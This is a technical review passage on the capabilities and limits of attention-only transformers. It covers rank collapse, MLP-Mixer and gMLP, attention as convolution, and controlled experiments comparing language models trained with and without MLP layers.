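Attention also has limits, and Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) describe several in *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* before training language models without MLP layers. One, known from the work of Elhage and colleagues, is that an attention layer with fixed attention weights is linear in the vectors it receives (here, after normalisation). Any nonlinearity other than normalisation must come from how the attention weights change with the input.

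A second limit is that each head can only output a weighted average of the value vectors, because attention weights are positive and sum to 1. The value vectors are themselves linear transformations of the vectors in the context. If two value vectors are the single numbers 2 and 3, the average can be 2.5 but never 6. The output weights can rescale the average, but only by the same factor for every input. Even so, an average can carry information that neither token's vector contains. The XOR head's output lies between two extremes, and later layers can use its position to determine whether the bits match. Ndubuaku and colleagues' conclusion that an attention layer selects and transports content already in the context therefore describes the value vectors fairly but understates what the attention weights can do.

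The third limit is the most severe. With only one token in the sequence, softmax has a single score to work with and must give it a weight of 1. The heads can't choose anything, so each layer adds a fixed linear transformation of the normalised vector:

$$x_{\ell+1} = \left(I + \frac{B_\ell}{\rho_\ell}\right) x_\ell.$$

Here $B_\ell$ is a constant matrix built from the layer's value and output weights, and $\rho_\ell$ is the root-mean-square of $x_\ell$, which the normalisation divides by. The whole network is a product of such factors, so it is a linear map apart from one input-dependent number per layer, $\rho_\ell$.

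Flipping the sign of $x_\ell$ leaves $\rho_\ell$ unchanged, so flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output, however deep the network is. A SiLU neuron doesn't behave this way, since $\mathrm{SiLU}(1) = 0.731$ but $\mathrm{SiLU}(-1) = -0.269$. An attention-only network of this kind therefore cannot reproduce even one SiLU neuron on a text of length one. With a causal mask, the same holds at the first position of any longer text, because that position attends only to itself.

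### Rank collapse

Averaging causes another problem when many attention layers follow one another. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that, under certain conditions, the vectors at all positions rapidly become the same in a network of attention layers without MLP layers or residual connections. This is called rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all equal has rank one.

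To measure it, they subtract from every position's vector the single vector that best approximates them all, and take the size of what is left. Call this the spread, $r$. For a network with one head per layer, the spread after $L$ layers satisfies

$$r_L \le c^{(3^L - 1)/2}\; r_0^{\,3^L},$$

where $c$ depends on the size of the weights. If $c = 1$ and the spread starts at 0.1, it is at most $10^{-3}$ after one layer, $10^{-9}$ after two and $10^{-27}$ after three. Repeated averaging with fixed weights would normally shrink the spread by only a constant factor each time.

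The cube arises because similar vectors also produce similar attention patterns. Each position's vector is the common vector plus a small deviation. Two positions attend differently only because of the part of the score that multiplies the attending position's deviation by the deviation of the position it attends to, so the differences between attention patterns are about as large as the spread squared. The heads then use these patterns to average the deviations, which adds a third factor of the spread.

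The bound guarantees collapse only if the weights and the initial spread are small enough, but Dong and colleagues observed it well beyond that range in experiments. They removed the residual connections from the language models BERT, ALBERT and XLNet and ran them on 32 excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. The vectors quickly converged in all three models, both before and after training. The MLP layers were still in place but seemed to do little to prevent this. In theory, they should slow the collapse because an MLP layer can magnify small differences. Dong and colleagues caution that removing the residual connections gave the trained MLP layers inputs unlike any they had received in training. The researchers expect a retrained network to collapse more slowly.

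Residual connections help because they let information bypass layers. The output of an attention-only network with residual connections is a sum over paths, and at each layer a path either goes through one head or skips the layer. A network with six layers and two heads per layer has 729 paths. Only 64 of them pass through a head in every layer, and one skips every layer and delivers the input unchanged.

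Dong and colleagues proved that, with residual connections, infinitely many weight settings keep the spread from shrinking. Their simplest example sets all the value weights to zero, so that the attention layers do nothing. This existence proof doesn't establish that trained models avoid collapse, so the evidence for that has to come from experiments. In one experiment, they trained small models to memorise labels, sort letters and find the convex hull of a set of points, then computed answers from paths of a single length. Paths through one head reached accuracies above 80%, 60% and 65% on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing.

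Ndubuaku and colleagues object that nobody trains networks without residual connections. Their own attention-only models, which had residual connections, trained successfully with 48 layers as long as the queries and keys were normalised. Rank collapse is therefore a much stronger reason to keep residual connections than to keep MLP layers.

### Why the conversion still works

The attention heads constructed to replace an MLP layer stay within all these limits of attention. Their only nonlinearity, the sigmoid, is in the attention weights. Each head outputs a weighted average of $z\,u$ and zero, which is enough because $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ always lies between 0 and $z$.

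The bias token also lets the construction work for a text of one token. The sign-flipping argument would otherwise rule this out, but every ordinary token now has two positions to attend to.

Apart from rank collapse, residual connections matter because the constructed heads write zero to the bias token, and only the residual connection preserves the coordinate that marks it. Huben and Morris point out that without this connection the marker would vanish after the first converted layer. Every score in the next converted layer would then be 0, so each head would divide its attention equally between the token and the bias token and output $\tfrac{1}{2} z\,u$, which is linear.

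### MLPs that receive every position at once

The copying proof depends on an MLP layer processing each position separately. An MLP that takes the whole sequence as a single input can move information between positions, and in 2021 two Google teams used MLPs of this sort to replace attention.

In *MLP-Mixer*, Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021) cut an image into patches and arranged the patch vectors in a table, with a row for each patch and a column for each coordinate. An ordinary transformer MLP layer processes each row separately. MLP-Mixer alternates such layers with MLPs that process each column separately, so that each output can depend on every patch. After pretraining on 300 million images, the largest version classified 87.94% of ImageNet test images correctly, against 88.55% for a comparable transformer, and ran 2.5 times as fast. With only ImageNet's 1.3 million training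 images, a smaller version was about 3 percentage points less accurate than its transformer counterpart. The two had reached very similar training losses, so the Mixer model's lower accuracy came from worse generalisation.

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Pay Attention to MLPs*, introduced gMLP, which adds one mixing step inside an otherwise ordinary MLP layer. It splits the hidden units into two halves, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, and computes

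$$Z_1 \odot (W Z_2 + b),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $W$ is an $n \times n$ matrix for a sequence of $n$ positions. Training starts with $W$ near zero and $b$ equal to 1, so each layer begins as a normal MLP layer and acquires mixing gradually.

gMLP models with about 100 million parameters nearly matched transformers at filling in missing words, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 4.35 against 4.26. At about 360 million parameters, gMLP was slightly ahead, at 3.43 against 3.47. Although the larger models had similar perplexity, gMLP was less accurate than the transformer at judging whether one sentence follows from another (84.6% against 86.3%) and more accurate at classifying the sentiment of a sentence (95.1% against 92.8%). Liu and colleagues found that adding a small amount of single-head attention put gMLP ahead of transformers on every language task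 they tried.

The main difference from attention is that $W$ stays the same for every input. A fixed matrix can copy from three positions back, but it can't copy from wherever the current token last appeared, as an induction head does. Multiplying by $Z_1$ adds some dependence on content, but it doesn't change which positions $W$ reads from.

Fixed mixing weights also tie the model to one input length. *Visual Attention Network* (2022) lists this as a drawback of gMLP, which can only process images of a fixed size. Tolstikhin and colleagues had to enlarge MLP-Mixer's weight matrices before fine-tuning it on higher-resolution images, and their method worked only if the number of patches grew by a square factor, such as 4 or 9. The weight matrix is small for short inputs, and *VeloxNet* (2026) still uses gMLP's mixing step in a compact image classifier. An unrestricted $W$ has 2,401 weights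 for 49 positions, but would have 10 billion for 100,000 positions.

If length is not an issue, an MLP that receives the whole input can do surprisingly well. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) reports that, in small, controlled settings, plain MLPs learned to pick up a task from examples in their input about as well as transformers trained with the same amount of computation.

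Researchers had already shown that transformers can approximate any continuous function of a context and a query. In *Is In-Context Universality Enough?*, Kratsios and Furuya (2025) proved that MLPs can do so too, to any desired accuracy on all but a small fraction of inputs. They treat a context as an unordered list of $N$ distinct tokens and their frequencies, in which each token occurs at most $C$ times.

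Both $N$ and $C$ must be chosen before the MLP is built, and the theorem's upper bound on the required size grows in proportion to $N^{2C}$. For Kratsios and Furuya's example of a short sentence, with $N = 6$ and $C = 7$, this factor is about 78 billion. Smaller networks may suffice. A transformer reuses the same weights for every position and every pair of positions, so it doesn't need a separate network for each length.

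Kratsios and Furuya conclude that the range of functions a transformer can approximate doesn't explain its advantage over MLPs. They suggest looking at inductive bias (the tendency of an architecture and its training to favour some solutions over others) or training stability.

### Attention as convolution

Liu and colleagues also examined the mixing matrices that gMLP had learned. In both images and text, the weight between two positions depended mostly on how far apart they were and in which direction. The model had learned to perform something close to a convolution, the standard operation of image-recognition networks before transformers. A convolution with a $K \times K$ kernel computes each pixel's output from the $K^2$ pixels in a square around it:

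$$y_q = \sum_{\Delta} W_\Delta\, x_{q+\Delta} + b.$$

The matrix $W_\Delta$ depends only on the shift $\Delta$ from the current pixel $q$, so the same matrices apply everywhere in the image.

Attention can do this as well. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, proved that $K^2$ heads can compute any $K \times K$ convolution, if each head is wide enough. They assign one shift $\Delta$ to each head and give a pixel at shift $\delta$ the score

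$$-\alpha \lVert \delta - \Delta \rVert^2.$$

The score is highest at $\delta = \Delta$. As $\alpha$ grows, softmax concentrates attention on that pixel, and in standard 32-bit arithmetic $\alpha = 46$ is enough to put all of it there. The head's value and output weights then supply $W_\Delta$. A $3 \times 3$ convolution takes nine heads.

So far this resembles Huben and Morris's theorem, but Cordonnier and colleagues also checked what trained heads do. They wrote, "Universality results do not reveal how a machine solves a task." They trained networks of six attention layers with nine heads each on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and plotted where each head attended. They compared three ways of computing the attention scores. ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, reached 93.8% accuracy on the same test.

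| What the attention scores depend on | Test accuracy | Match with the construction |
|---|---|---|
| Position, through the formula above | 93.8% | Heads spread out into a grid around the pixel, close to it in layers 1 and 2 and more widely in layers 3 to 6 |
| Position, through a learned encoding | 91.8% | Some heads attend to single pixels at fixed shifts in layers 1 and 2, and partly in layer 3 |
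| Position and image content | 87.1% | Some heads do so in layers 2 and 3 |

The learned heads match the construction best in the networks whose design most favours it. In the first network, the formula forces every head to attend to a round patch at some fixed shift, and training only chooses the patch's centre and width. The second network's result is more impressive, because the encoding started as random vectors and nothing required a head to pick out a single pixel. The third network is closest to the attention layers that people normally use, but the construction describes only some heads in two of its six layers. Other heads attended according to content, which a convolution can't do.

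For the heads that do match, attention maps are unusually good evidence, because a group of heads that always attend to fixed shifts computes a convolution whatever its value weights are. Determining how much the network relies on these heads would take an intervention. Cordonnier and colleagues' proof extends to one-dimensional sequences such as text, but they had not looked at trained language models, so they claimed only that attention has the capacity to convolve a sequence.

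Later researchers used the construction to set the weights before training. *ConViT* (2021) initializes most of an image transformer's attention layers as convolutions, and *Transformed CNNs* (2021) converts the layers of a trained convolutional network into attention layers. Gradient descent then doesn't have to find these weights, though it may still move away from them.

### Context as a change to MLP weights

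Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a prompt has the same effect on a transformer block as a small change to the block's MLP weights. This equivalence seems at first to give MLP layers a role in handling context.

In the simplest case, without residual connections, the MLP layer receives only the attention layer's output. Let $h$ be that output at the current token when the context is missing, and $h'$ the output when it is present. The first MLP matrix $W$ turns these into $Wh$ and $Wh'$. Now define

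$$\Delta W = \frac{W(h' - h)\,h^\top}{\lVert h \rVert^2}.$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $h$ gives $W(h' - h)$, so $(W + \Delta W)h = Wh'$. The altered MLP layer, running without the context, produces exactly what the original produces with it. For example, take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad h = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad h' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

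Both $Wh'$ and $(W + \Delta W)h$ equal $(3, 2)$. $\Delta W$ has rank one and is the smallest change to $W$ that makes the two results match. With residual connections, the formula also needs a change to a bias vector. Dherin and colleagues computed the changes for every layer of a ten-layer transformer and found that the two ways of running it agreed to about one part in a million.

This doesn't contradict the copying proof, because $\Delta W$ contains $h'$, which only the attention layer can supply. In the copying task, the MLP layer at the second position would need one change to its weights when $a = 0$ and another when $a = 1$, and a fixed MLP layer can't have both. The change also depends on the current token, so it differs between positions. Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because the model never computes it and its MLP weights don't change.

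The equivalence also does not depend on training. It holds for random weights, and for a recurrent network in place of attention, because any change in the input to a matrix can be rewritten as a change in the matrix. Dherin and colleagues also describe the successive updates, one for each token added to the context, as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any sequence of additive updates can be written in that form.

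Their experiments lend the idea some support. Using a transformer trained on linear regression problems, they compared the implicit updates with ordinary fine-tuning of the MLP weights on the same examples. The two reduced the error at similar rates and changed the weights in similar directions. In a one-layer model, they also looked for a single weight change that could replace the context for any query. They fitted this change to as many as 100 queries and tested it on 100 new ones. The more queries they fitted it to, the closer its output on the new ones came to the full model's. Once computed, such a change could let a model drop the prompt, but computing it required first running attention over the context for each fitted query.

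## Language models trained without MLP layers

Experiments are needed to show how well a language model trained without MLP layers predicts text, but a fair experiment is hard to design. Removing the MLP layers reduces the model's parameters, computation and nonlinear steps all at once. The experiment also needs a comparison model that has MLP layers. In *Is More Data Worth the Cost?*, Wiegand, Hrycej and colleagues (2026) trained a single-head attention-only model to study the effect of dataset size, but they trained no counterpart with MLP layers, so their results don't show whether MLP layers are needed.

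In July 2026, Ndubuaku and colleagues published a much more careful comparison of one attention-only model with three standard models, each of which matches it in a different respect.

### One attention-only model and three counterparts

All four models have a residual stream of 512 numbers. They trained on 105 billion tokens, about one and a half passes through SYNTH, a synthetic corpus of questions, worked reasoning and answers. Compute is given in billions of arithmetic operations (GFLOPs) per training token.

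| Model | Layers | Parameters | Compute per token | Loss (nats) | Lead over attention-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-only | 20 attention layers | 24.1M | 0.40 | 2.07 | – |
| Standard, same depth | 20 blocks | 87.1M | 0.72 | 1.60 | 0.470 |
| Standard, same compute | 9 blocks | 43M | 0.39 | 1.81 | 0.263 |
| Standard, same parameters | 4 blocks | 24.1M | 0.20 | 2.07 | 0.0055 |

The last row compares 20 attention layers with 4 standard blocks because they have the same number of parameters. In these models, pairs of heads share keys and values, so an attention layer has only $3d^2$ parameters. The gated MLP layer has $12d^2$, so a standard block, which contains one layer of each kind, has as many parameters as five attention layers.

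The two models have about the same number of parameters, but the attention-only model reaches near-parity with about twice the training compute. Each attention layer compares every token with others in a context of 2,048 tokens, which takes computation but no parameters. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter, the parameters account for about 0.14 GFLOPs per token in either model. The comparisons add roughly 0.25 GFLOPs for the attention-only model's 20 attention layers, but only 0.05 for the other model's 4.

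Ndubuaku and colleagues also tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. With each of two optimisers, Muon and AdamW, they widened the search until both higher and lower rates gave a worse loss. The best rate for the standard model was twice the attention-only model's with Muon and four times with AdamW, so a single shared rate would have put one design at a disadvantage.

### How large the gaps are

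At matched depth, the standard model had 3.6 times as many parameters as the model without MLP layers and led it by 0.47 nats, so it gave the correct next token about 1.6 times as much probability (as a geometric average). It gave 1.3 times as much at matched compute and about half a percent more at matched parameters.

That last gap is tiny but probably real. It was 0.0055 nats in one pair of runs and 0.0054 in another, larger than the 0.0015 difference between two versions of the same model that should have trained identically. In a third pair, the standard model became unstable near the end of training and finished 0.049 nats behind. Leaving that pair out is the cautious choice, because including it would put the attention-only models ahead on average.

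The gap narrowed with more training. In separate runs at matched parameter counts, it was 0.046 nats after 5 billion tokens, 0.019 after 30 billion and 0.0055 after 105 billion. The first figure exaggerates the trend because it matches the difference between the best attention-only run, which used Muon, and the best standard run, which used AdamW. When both used Muon, the gap at 5 billion tokens was 0.029 nats.

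Size mattered less over the range they tried. They trained five matched pairs on 31.5 billion tokens each. In the smallest pair, the attention-only model beat a standard model with only two blocks by 0.045 nats. From 16 to 57 million parameters (not counting embeddings), the standard models led by a consistent margin of about 0.02 nats.

Using the parameters freed by removing MLP layers to add more attention layers also helps only up to a point. Among attention-only models with the same number of parameters, the one with 20 layers had the lowest loss. Models with 8, 32 and 48 layers had losses 0.02 to 0.04 nats higher.

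### Where the remaining gap lies

Before taking measurements, Ndubuaku and colleagues wrote down eight predictions. One was that the attention-only model would do worst on the answers to memorisation exercises, which fits the common view that MLP layers store facts. They instead found the largest gap in the questions that open each document.

| Part of the document | Share of tokens | Standard model's lead after 31B tokens | Lead after 105B tokens |
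|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 5.8% | 0.052 | 0.038 |
| Reasoning | 57.2% | 0.008 | −0.004 |
| Answer | 35.9% | 0.011 | −0.007 |
| Whole sample | 100% | 0.011 | −0.0025 |

After 31 billion tokens, the attention-only model was behind on answers that required memorisation but ahead on answers available in the prompt or the reasoning. By 105 billion tokens, it was ahead on every type of answer, including memorisation.

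Ndubuaku and colleagues concluded that the MLP layers help most where there is little earlier text to draw on. A question comes at the start of a document, so its tokens have few positions to attend to, and the first token can attend only to itself. By the time the model reaches the answer, the document includes a long stretch of reasoning that may already contain it.

The measurement needed labels that only the raw corpus has, so the team used a sample of 20,000 documents, nearly all of which both models had seen in training. The attention-only model was slightly ahead overall on this sample after 105 billion tokens, but it was slightly behind on unseen documents. The claim that the whole deficit lies in the questions therefore holds only for documents seen in training.

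Under the revised explanation, the gap should be larger on ordinary web text, between 0.02 and 0.05 nats, because context helps less there than in worked reasoning. The team registered this range before training a matched pair of models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and found a gap of 0.040 nats.

This success is weaker evidence than it appears. The new pair trained on about 31.5 billion tokens, and after that many tokens the gap on the synthetic corpus was already about 0.02, so a result at the bottom of the predicted range would have meant no change. The gap did double, as the explanation requires, but that result comes from one pair of runs, and web pages differ from the synthetic corpus in many ways besides how much the context helps.

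Two benchmarks gave mixed support. On SciQ, which asks science questions and supplies a passage containing the answer, the attention-only models averaged 74.2% and standard models of equal size averaged 66.1%. Every attention-only run scored higher than every standard run. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the standard models scored 13.4% and the attention-only models 11.1%. Ndubuaku and colleagues treat LAMBADA as a test of recall for these models because its passages look nothing like the models' training data.

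In the pair trained on web text, however, the attention-only model was ahead on LAMBADA (20.3% to 18.1%), and the SciQ advantage disappeared (70.5% to 70.7%). Ndubuaku and colleagues infer that whether a task tests recall or use of context depends on the training data as well as the task. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the LAMBADA result. A simple link between MLP layers and recall also doesn't easily explain why the 87-million-parameter standard model scored no better on LAMBADA than the attention-only model, despite having far more MLP parameters and a much lower loss.

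### Changes in the weights during training

To see how the models differed inside, the team tracked the stable rank of each weight matrix over training. If a matrix has singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how strongly it acts along different directions, its stable rank is

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

Singular values of 3, 0 and 0 give a stable rank of 1, while 3, 3 and 3 give a stable rank of 3. A matrix with a higher stable rank spreads its effect over more directions.

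In every model, the query and key matrices changed little after the first quarter of training. In the standard models, the stable rank of $W_2$, the MLP layer's second matrix, which writes to the residual stream, kept rising until the learning rate was close to its final decay. In the attention-only models, this rise occurred instead in the attention output projection, the half of the OV weights that writes a head's result to the residual stream.

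Ndubuaku and colleagues interpret the rise as content accumulating, and say this content moves to the output projection when there are no MLP layers. The pattern is consistent with their interpretation, but the model's design partly forces the pattern, since an attention-only layer has no other matrix that writes to the residual stream. Stable rank also doesn't measure what a matrix stores or when the model uses it. Showing that the output projection holds particular facts would require an intervention, such as editing the matrix and checking which answers change.

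### Similar loss without similar steps

The matched-parameter result is good evidence that attention can substitute for MLP layers when a model is trained without them. Given enough tokens, training produced a model that predicts this kind of text almost as well as a standard model does. This result is not evidence that the attention layers do what the standard model's MLP layers do.

The attention-only model can't be a neuron-by-neuron translation of the standard model. Huben and Morris's construction needs one head for each neuron, but the standard model's four blocks contain 8,192 MLP neurons and the attention-only model has only 160 heads. These are also SwiGLU neurons, which a single head can't reproduce exactly. The attention-only model mixes information between positions 20 times, compared with 4 times in the standard model.

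The two models compute different functions, since their average scores on SciQ differ by eight percentage points. A loss averaged over billions of tokens can hide such differences, because an advantage on one kind of token can cancel a disadvantage on another.

A second experiment supports the substitution claim with a larger model. *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (2025) compares a model with 24 attention layers and 122 million parameters to a 12-block GPT-2 model with 124 million, both trained on web text. Both models then predicted text from three other collections without further training. The attention-only model's loss was 0.10 nats higher on LAMBADA and 0.06 higher on Wikipedia text, but 0.23 lower on the Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text. The GPT-2 model's loss fell faster during training.

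In the same work, an attention-only model classified 69.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 72.4% for a standard vision transformer. The attention-only model had 15 million parameters and the standard one had 22 million, so the comparison does not separate the effect of removing MLP layers from the effect of using a smaller model.

### Persistent memory vectors

The idea of training without MLP layers is older. In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues replaced each MLP layer with learned vectors inside the attention layer. Besides the usual value vectors $v_s$, each head can attend to $N$ of these persistent vectors, which stay the same whatever the text:

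$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, v_s + \sum_{i=1}^{N} b_{ti}\, m_i.$$

Each $m_i$ is a learned value vector with its own learned key. One softmax produces all the weights $a_{ts}$ and $b_{ti}$, so more attention to the persistent vectors means less attention to the text. If $N$ equals the number of neurons in the MLP layer, the new layer has as many parameters as the whole block it replaces, apart from biases. Plain attention is nearly linear at the first position of a text, but the new layer is not, because the persistent vectors give each head several vectors to attend to even there.

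On enwik8, which tests character-by-character prediction of Wikipedia text, a 39-million-parameter version of the design reached 1.01 bits per character, slightly better than the 1.02 of a transformer of the same size. A 114-million-parameter version matched a 209-million-parameter transformer at 0.98. On text8, which uses a simplified form of the same kind of text, it was 0.01 bits per character worse than that transformer.

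Sukhbaatar and colleagues also found that models did worse when the text and the persistent vectors had separate softmaxes, so sharing one softmax helped. Models that kept a separate MLP layer but replaced its ReLU with softmax also did worse than the original design.

Without persistent vectors, the model performed poorly, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues took this as a sign of how important MLP layers are. But removing the vectors also cut the 36-layer model from 114 million parameters to 38 million. The comparison held depth fixed but not parameter count, so it doesn't separate the effect of losing the vectors from the effect of losing two thirds of the parameters.

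The success of persistent vectors is evidence that a model doesn't need a separate MLP layer, but it doesn't show whether ordinary attention is enough. Ndubuaku and colleagues tested this by removing the MLP layers and using their parameters for more attention layers.

### Why other studies find that MLP layers matter

*Attention Is Not All You Need: The Importance of Feedforward Networks in Transformer Models* (Gerber, 2025) came to the opposite conclusion. Gerber's standard model had 24 blocks, a stream of 1,024 numbers and 323 million parameters. Gerber compared models on book text (BookSum) and Wikipedia text (WikiText).

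| Model without MLP weights | Parameters | Standard model's lead on BookSum | Lead on WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same depth and width | 121M | 0.351 | 0.445 |
| Same depth, wider stream | 322M | 0.236 | 0.332 |
| Same width, 72 layers | 322M | 0.461 | 0.505 |

The results conflict partly because the experiments hold different things fixed. The first row compares models of equal depth, and its gaps resemble the 0.47 nats that Ndubuaku and colleagues found when they did the same. Their attention-only model is 0.47, 0.26 or 0.006 nats behind, depending on which standard model they compare it with. The same trained model can therefore support the conclusion that removing MLP layers hurts performance substantially or that it makes almost no difference.

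But Gerber's other two rows compare models with matched parameter counts, and the standard model still performs much better. The 72-layer model even did worse than the small one, although Ndubuaku and colleagues also used the freed parameters to add layers. Something besides parameter matching must explain this.

The most likely cause of Gerber's large gap is the small amount of training. Gerber made one pass through each dataset in sequences of 256 tokens, which comes to at most 37 million tokens for the books and 131 million for Wikipedia. That is less than half a token per parameter, while Ndubuaku and colleagues used more than 4,000 tokens per parameter. Their gap shrank with training, so a large gap after very little training is not surprising.

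Gerber also used a single learning rate for every model and trained each one once per dataset. Models with fewer MLP weights were harder to train, and the first settings Gerber tried worked only for the standard model. His zero-layer models kept the activation function after each attention layer, so they were not quite attention-only. The study is therefore better evidence that MLP layers speed up and stabilize training than it is that models need them.

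Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that training time had a similar effect on factual memory. They trained models on invented biographies and estimated how many bits of knowledge each model stored per parameter. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, models stored about 2 bits per parameter with or without MLP layers. When each fact appeared 100 times, removing the MLP layers reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. Removing MLP layers may therefore reduce memory for rare facts even if it doesn't for common ones.

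How parameters are divided between attention and MLP layers also matters. In *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*, Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 models with the total parameters and the number of layers held fixed, so shrinking the MLP layers left parameters for more attention heads in each layer. The loss was lowest at an intermediate split and rose if either kind of layer took too large a share. This doesn't contradict the near-parity at matched parameters, because that result came from adding layers.

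Their fitted formula is also of no use for a model without MLP layers. It describes the effect of the ratio $r$ of MLP to attention parameters with the expression

$$c_0 + c_1 \log r + \frac{c_2}{r},$$

which grows without limit as $r$ approaches zero. A real model's loss doesn't do that.

*Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models* (Ikeda, Yano and colleagues, 2025) held the same two things fixed but removed MLP layers from some blocks and enlarged them in others. Putting all the MLP parameters into 10% to 30% of the blocks made models worse on nearly every test. Putting them into the middle 70% improved the average score over the usual uniform layout, by 1.3% in the largest model (1.2 billion parameters). So a model can do without MLP layers in its first and last few blocks, at least if the remaining MLP layers are enlarged.

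### Limits of scale and data

The controlled study covers models with 6 to 87 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than leading language models. Models of this size do no better than guessing on harder benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, so their scores can't show whether the attention-only model lacks knowledge that a larger standard model would have.

Ndubuaku and colleagues also varied model size and training length separately. The gap stayed flat as models grew with training fixed at 31.5 billion tokens, and it shrank with longer training at a fixed size of 24 million parameters. Nobody has checked whether longer training would also narrow the gap for a much larger attention-only model.

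The data probably favours attention. SYNTH consists mostly of worked reasoning, where earlier text is unusually helpful. The one experiment on web text had a gap twice as large at the same budget. Ndubuaku and colleagues expect a wider gap in larger models trained on text that requires more stored knowledge.

They also have a commercial interest in the result. They work at Cactus Compute, whose software runs the company's own *Needle*, a 26-million-parameter model without MLP layers that turns requests into function calls. However, the standard model performs clearly better at matched compute, so they suggest attention-only models mainly for devices where memory is scarcer than computing power.

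## Which layer learns a fixed association and which learns to copy from context

Models trained without MLP layers have to store everything they learn in their other weights. In a standard model, training could put much of the same information in either the attention layers or the MLP layers. For example, "the" is a likely next word after "John gave a book to", and a model can predict it from "to" alone. Either an MLP layer or an attention head that attends to the current token can store that association. But predicting "Mary" because the name appeared earlier in the sentence requires attention.

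In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) designed a small task that requires both learning a fixed association and copying from context, and tracked which layer learned each during training.

### The noisy recall task

Every sequence contains a trigger token, written q here, which usually appears several times. The token after q is either the sequence's target, which varies from one sequence to the next, or a noise token, #, which never varies. The sequence ends with q, and the model must predict what follows. Here are two shortened examples:

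| Target | Sequence | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| m | r q m e a q # t o q m s q | m or # |
| d | h q # i q d n e s q d a q | d or # |

The noise token, #, follows q with probability $\alpha$, which was 0.5 in the main experiment. The best possible prediction therefore gives # and the target a probability of 0.5 each. A model can predict # from the current token, q, alone, but to predict the target it must look back at what followed q earlier.

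### Where the two-layer model stores each part

Chen and colleagues trained a transformer with two attention layers and two MLP layers on sequences of 256 characters. The vocabulary had 65 ordinary characters, whose statistics came from a small collection of Shakespeare, plus the noise token #. Within about five training steps, the model gave # a probability close to 1. It took longer to learn to find the target, which it did by forming an induction head, and the probability of # settled near 0.5.

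They then removed the second MLP layer from the trained model. The remaining layers gave the target a probability of about 0.98, although the noise token # had been the right answer half the time in training. The model therefore depended on that MLP layer to predict #.

The attention weights are consistent with this account. The second-layer head attended to earlier places where the target followed q and skipped those where # followed q. An induction head doesn't normally do this. A model pretrained on sequences without noise attended to whatever followed the trigger, including #, and learned to skip # only when the researchers fine-tuned it on noisy sequences.

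Removing the first MLP layer instead of the second made the model predict # with high probability, so finding the target depended on an MLP layer as well as on attention. The location of the noise association varied with the architecture. When the second MLP layer was linear, removing either MLP layer made the model favour the target, and removing the first worked better.

### Why the MLP layer learns the noise first

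To explain the order of learning, Chen and colleagues analysed a simpler model with one attention layer and one MLP layer. The MLP layer has no activation function, so it is a single matrix. The vector at each position already includes the previous token, so the model does not need to perform the first step of an induction head. The embeddings are orthogonal and fixed, and the trainable weights start at zero.

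At the start, this model gives all $N+1$ tokens the same probability. One step of gradient descent then raises the score of any token that is the right answer more often than the model predicts. At the last position, the MLP layer always receives the vector for q. The right answer is # in a fraction $\alpha$ of the sequences, so a step with learning rate $\eta_f$ raises the score of # by about $\eta_f\,\alpha$.

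The value matrix, which here makes up all of the OV weights, receives a much less distinctive input. Attention is still uniform, so the input is the average of all the vectors in the sequence, which has a component of only about $1/N$ along each token's direction. The gradient step links this average to #. On a new sequence, the strength of the link is the inner product of two such averages, which is a sum of $N$ terms of size $1/N^2$, or $1/N$.

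The theorem adds the sampling error. Let $\Delta$ be the lead of # over the highest-scoring other token after one step on $m$ sequences of length $T$. With high probability, for large $N$ and $T$,

$$\Delta_{\text{MLP}} = \eta_f \left[\alpha \pm O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{m}}\right)\right],$$

$$\Delta_{\text{attn}} = \eta_v \left[\frac{\alpha}{N} \pm O\!\left(\sqrt{\Big(\frac{1}{TN}+\frac{1}{N^2}\Big)\frac{\log N}{m}} + \frac{\log N}{m}\right)\right].$$

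The MLP layer has a usable signal once $m$ is a moderate multiple of $\log N$. For the value matrix, the last error term must fall below $\alpha/N$, which takes about $N$ sequences, up to a logarithmic factor. A learning rate $N$ times as large would let the value matrix learn as fast as the MLP layer, but it would also magnify the error. These are upper bounds on the error, so they show that this many sequences are enough, but not that fewer would fail.

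Chen and colleagues emphasise noise in the gradients, but the size of the signal probably mattered more in their two-layer experiment. Each training step used 512 sequences. With this batch size, $N = 65$ and $T = 256$, their formulas for the simple model give the MLP layer a signal of about 0.5, more than 20 times its standard error. A typical entry of the value matrix linking a token to # gets a signal of only 0.0077, about 18 times its standard error. Both signals are well above the noise, but at equal learning rates the MLP layer's is 65 times as large.

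This advantage in speed may depend on the optimiser. The two-layer experiment used plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas language models usually train with variants of Adam, which rescales the update to each weight and so can shrink such differences. Chen and colleagues tried Adam on a related task in which the model must also count which candidate appears more often. A five-layer model failed to converge, but in models with three and four layers, reducing the last MLP layer's input weights to 1% of their rank clearly improved predictions, which suggests that the noise was still in that layer.

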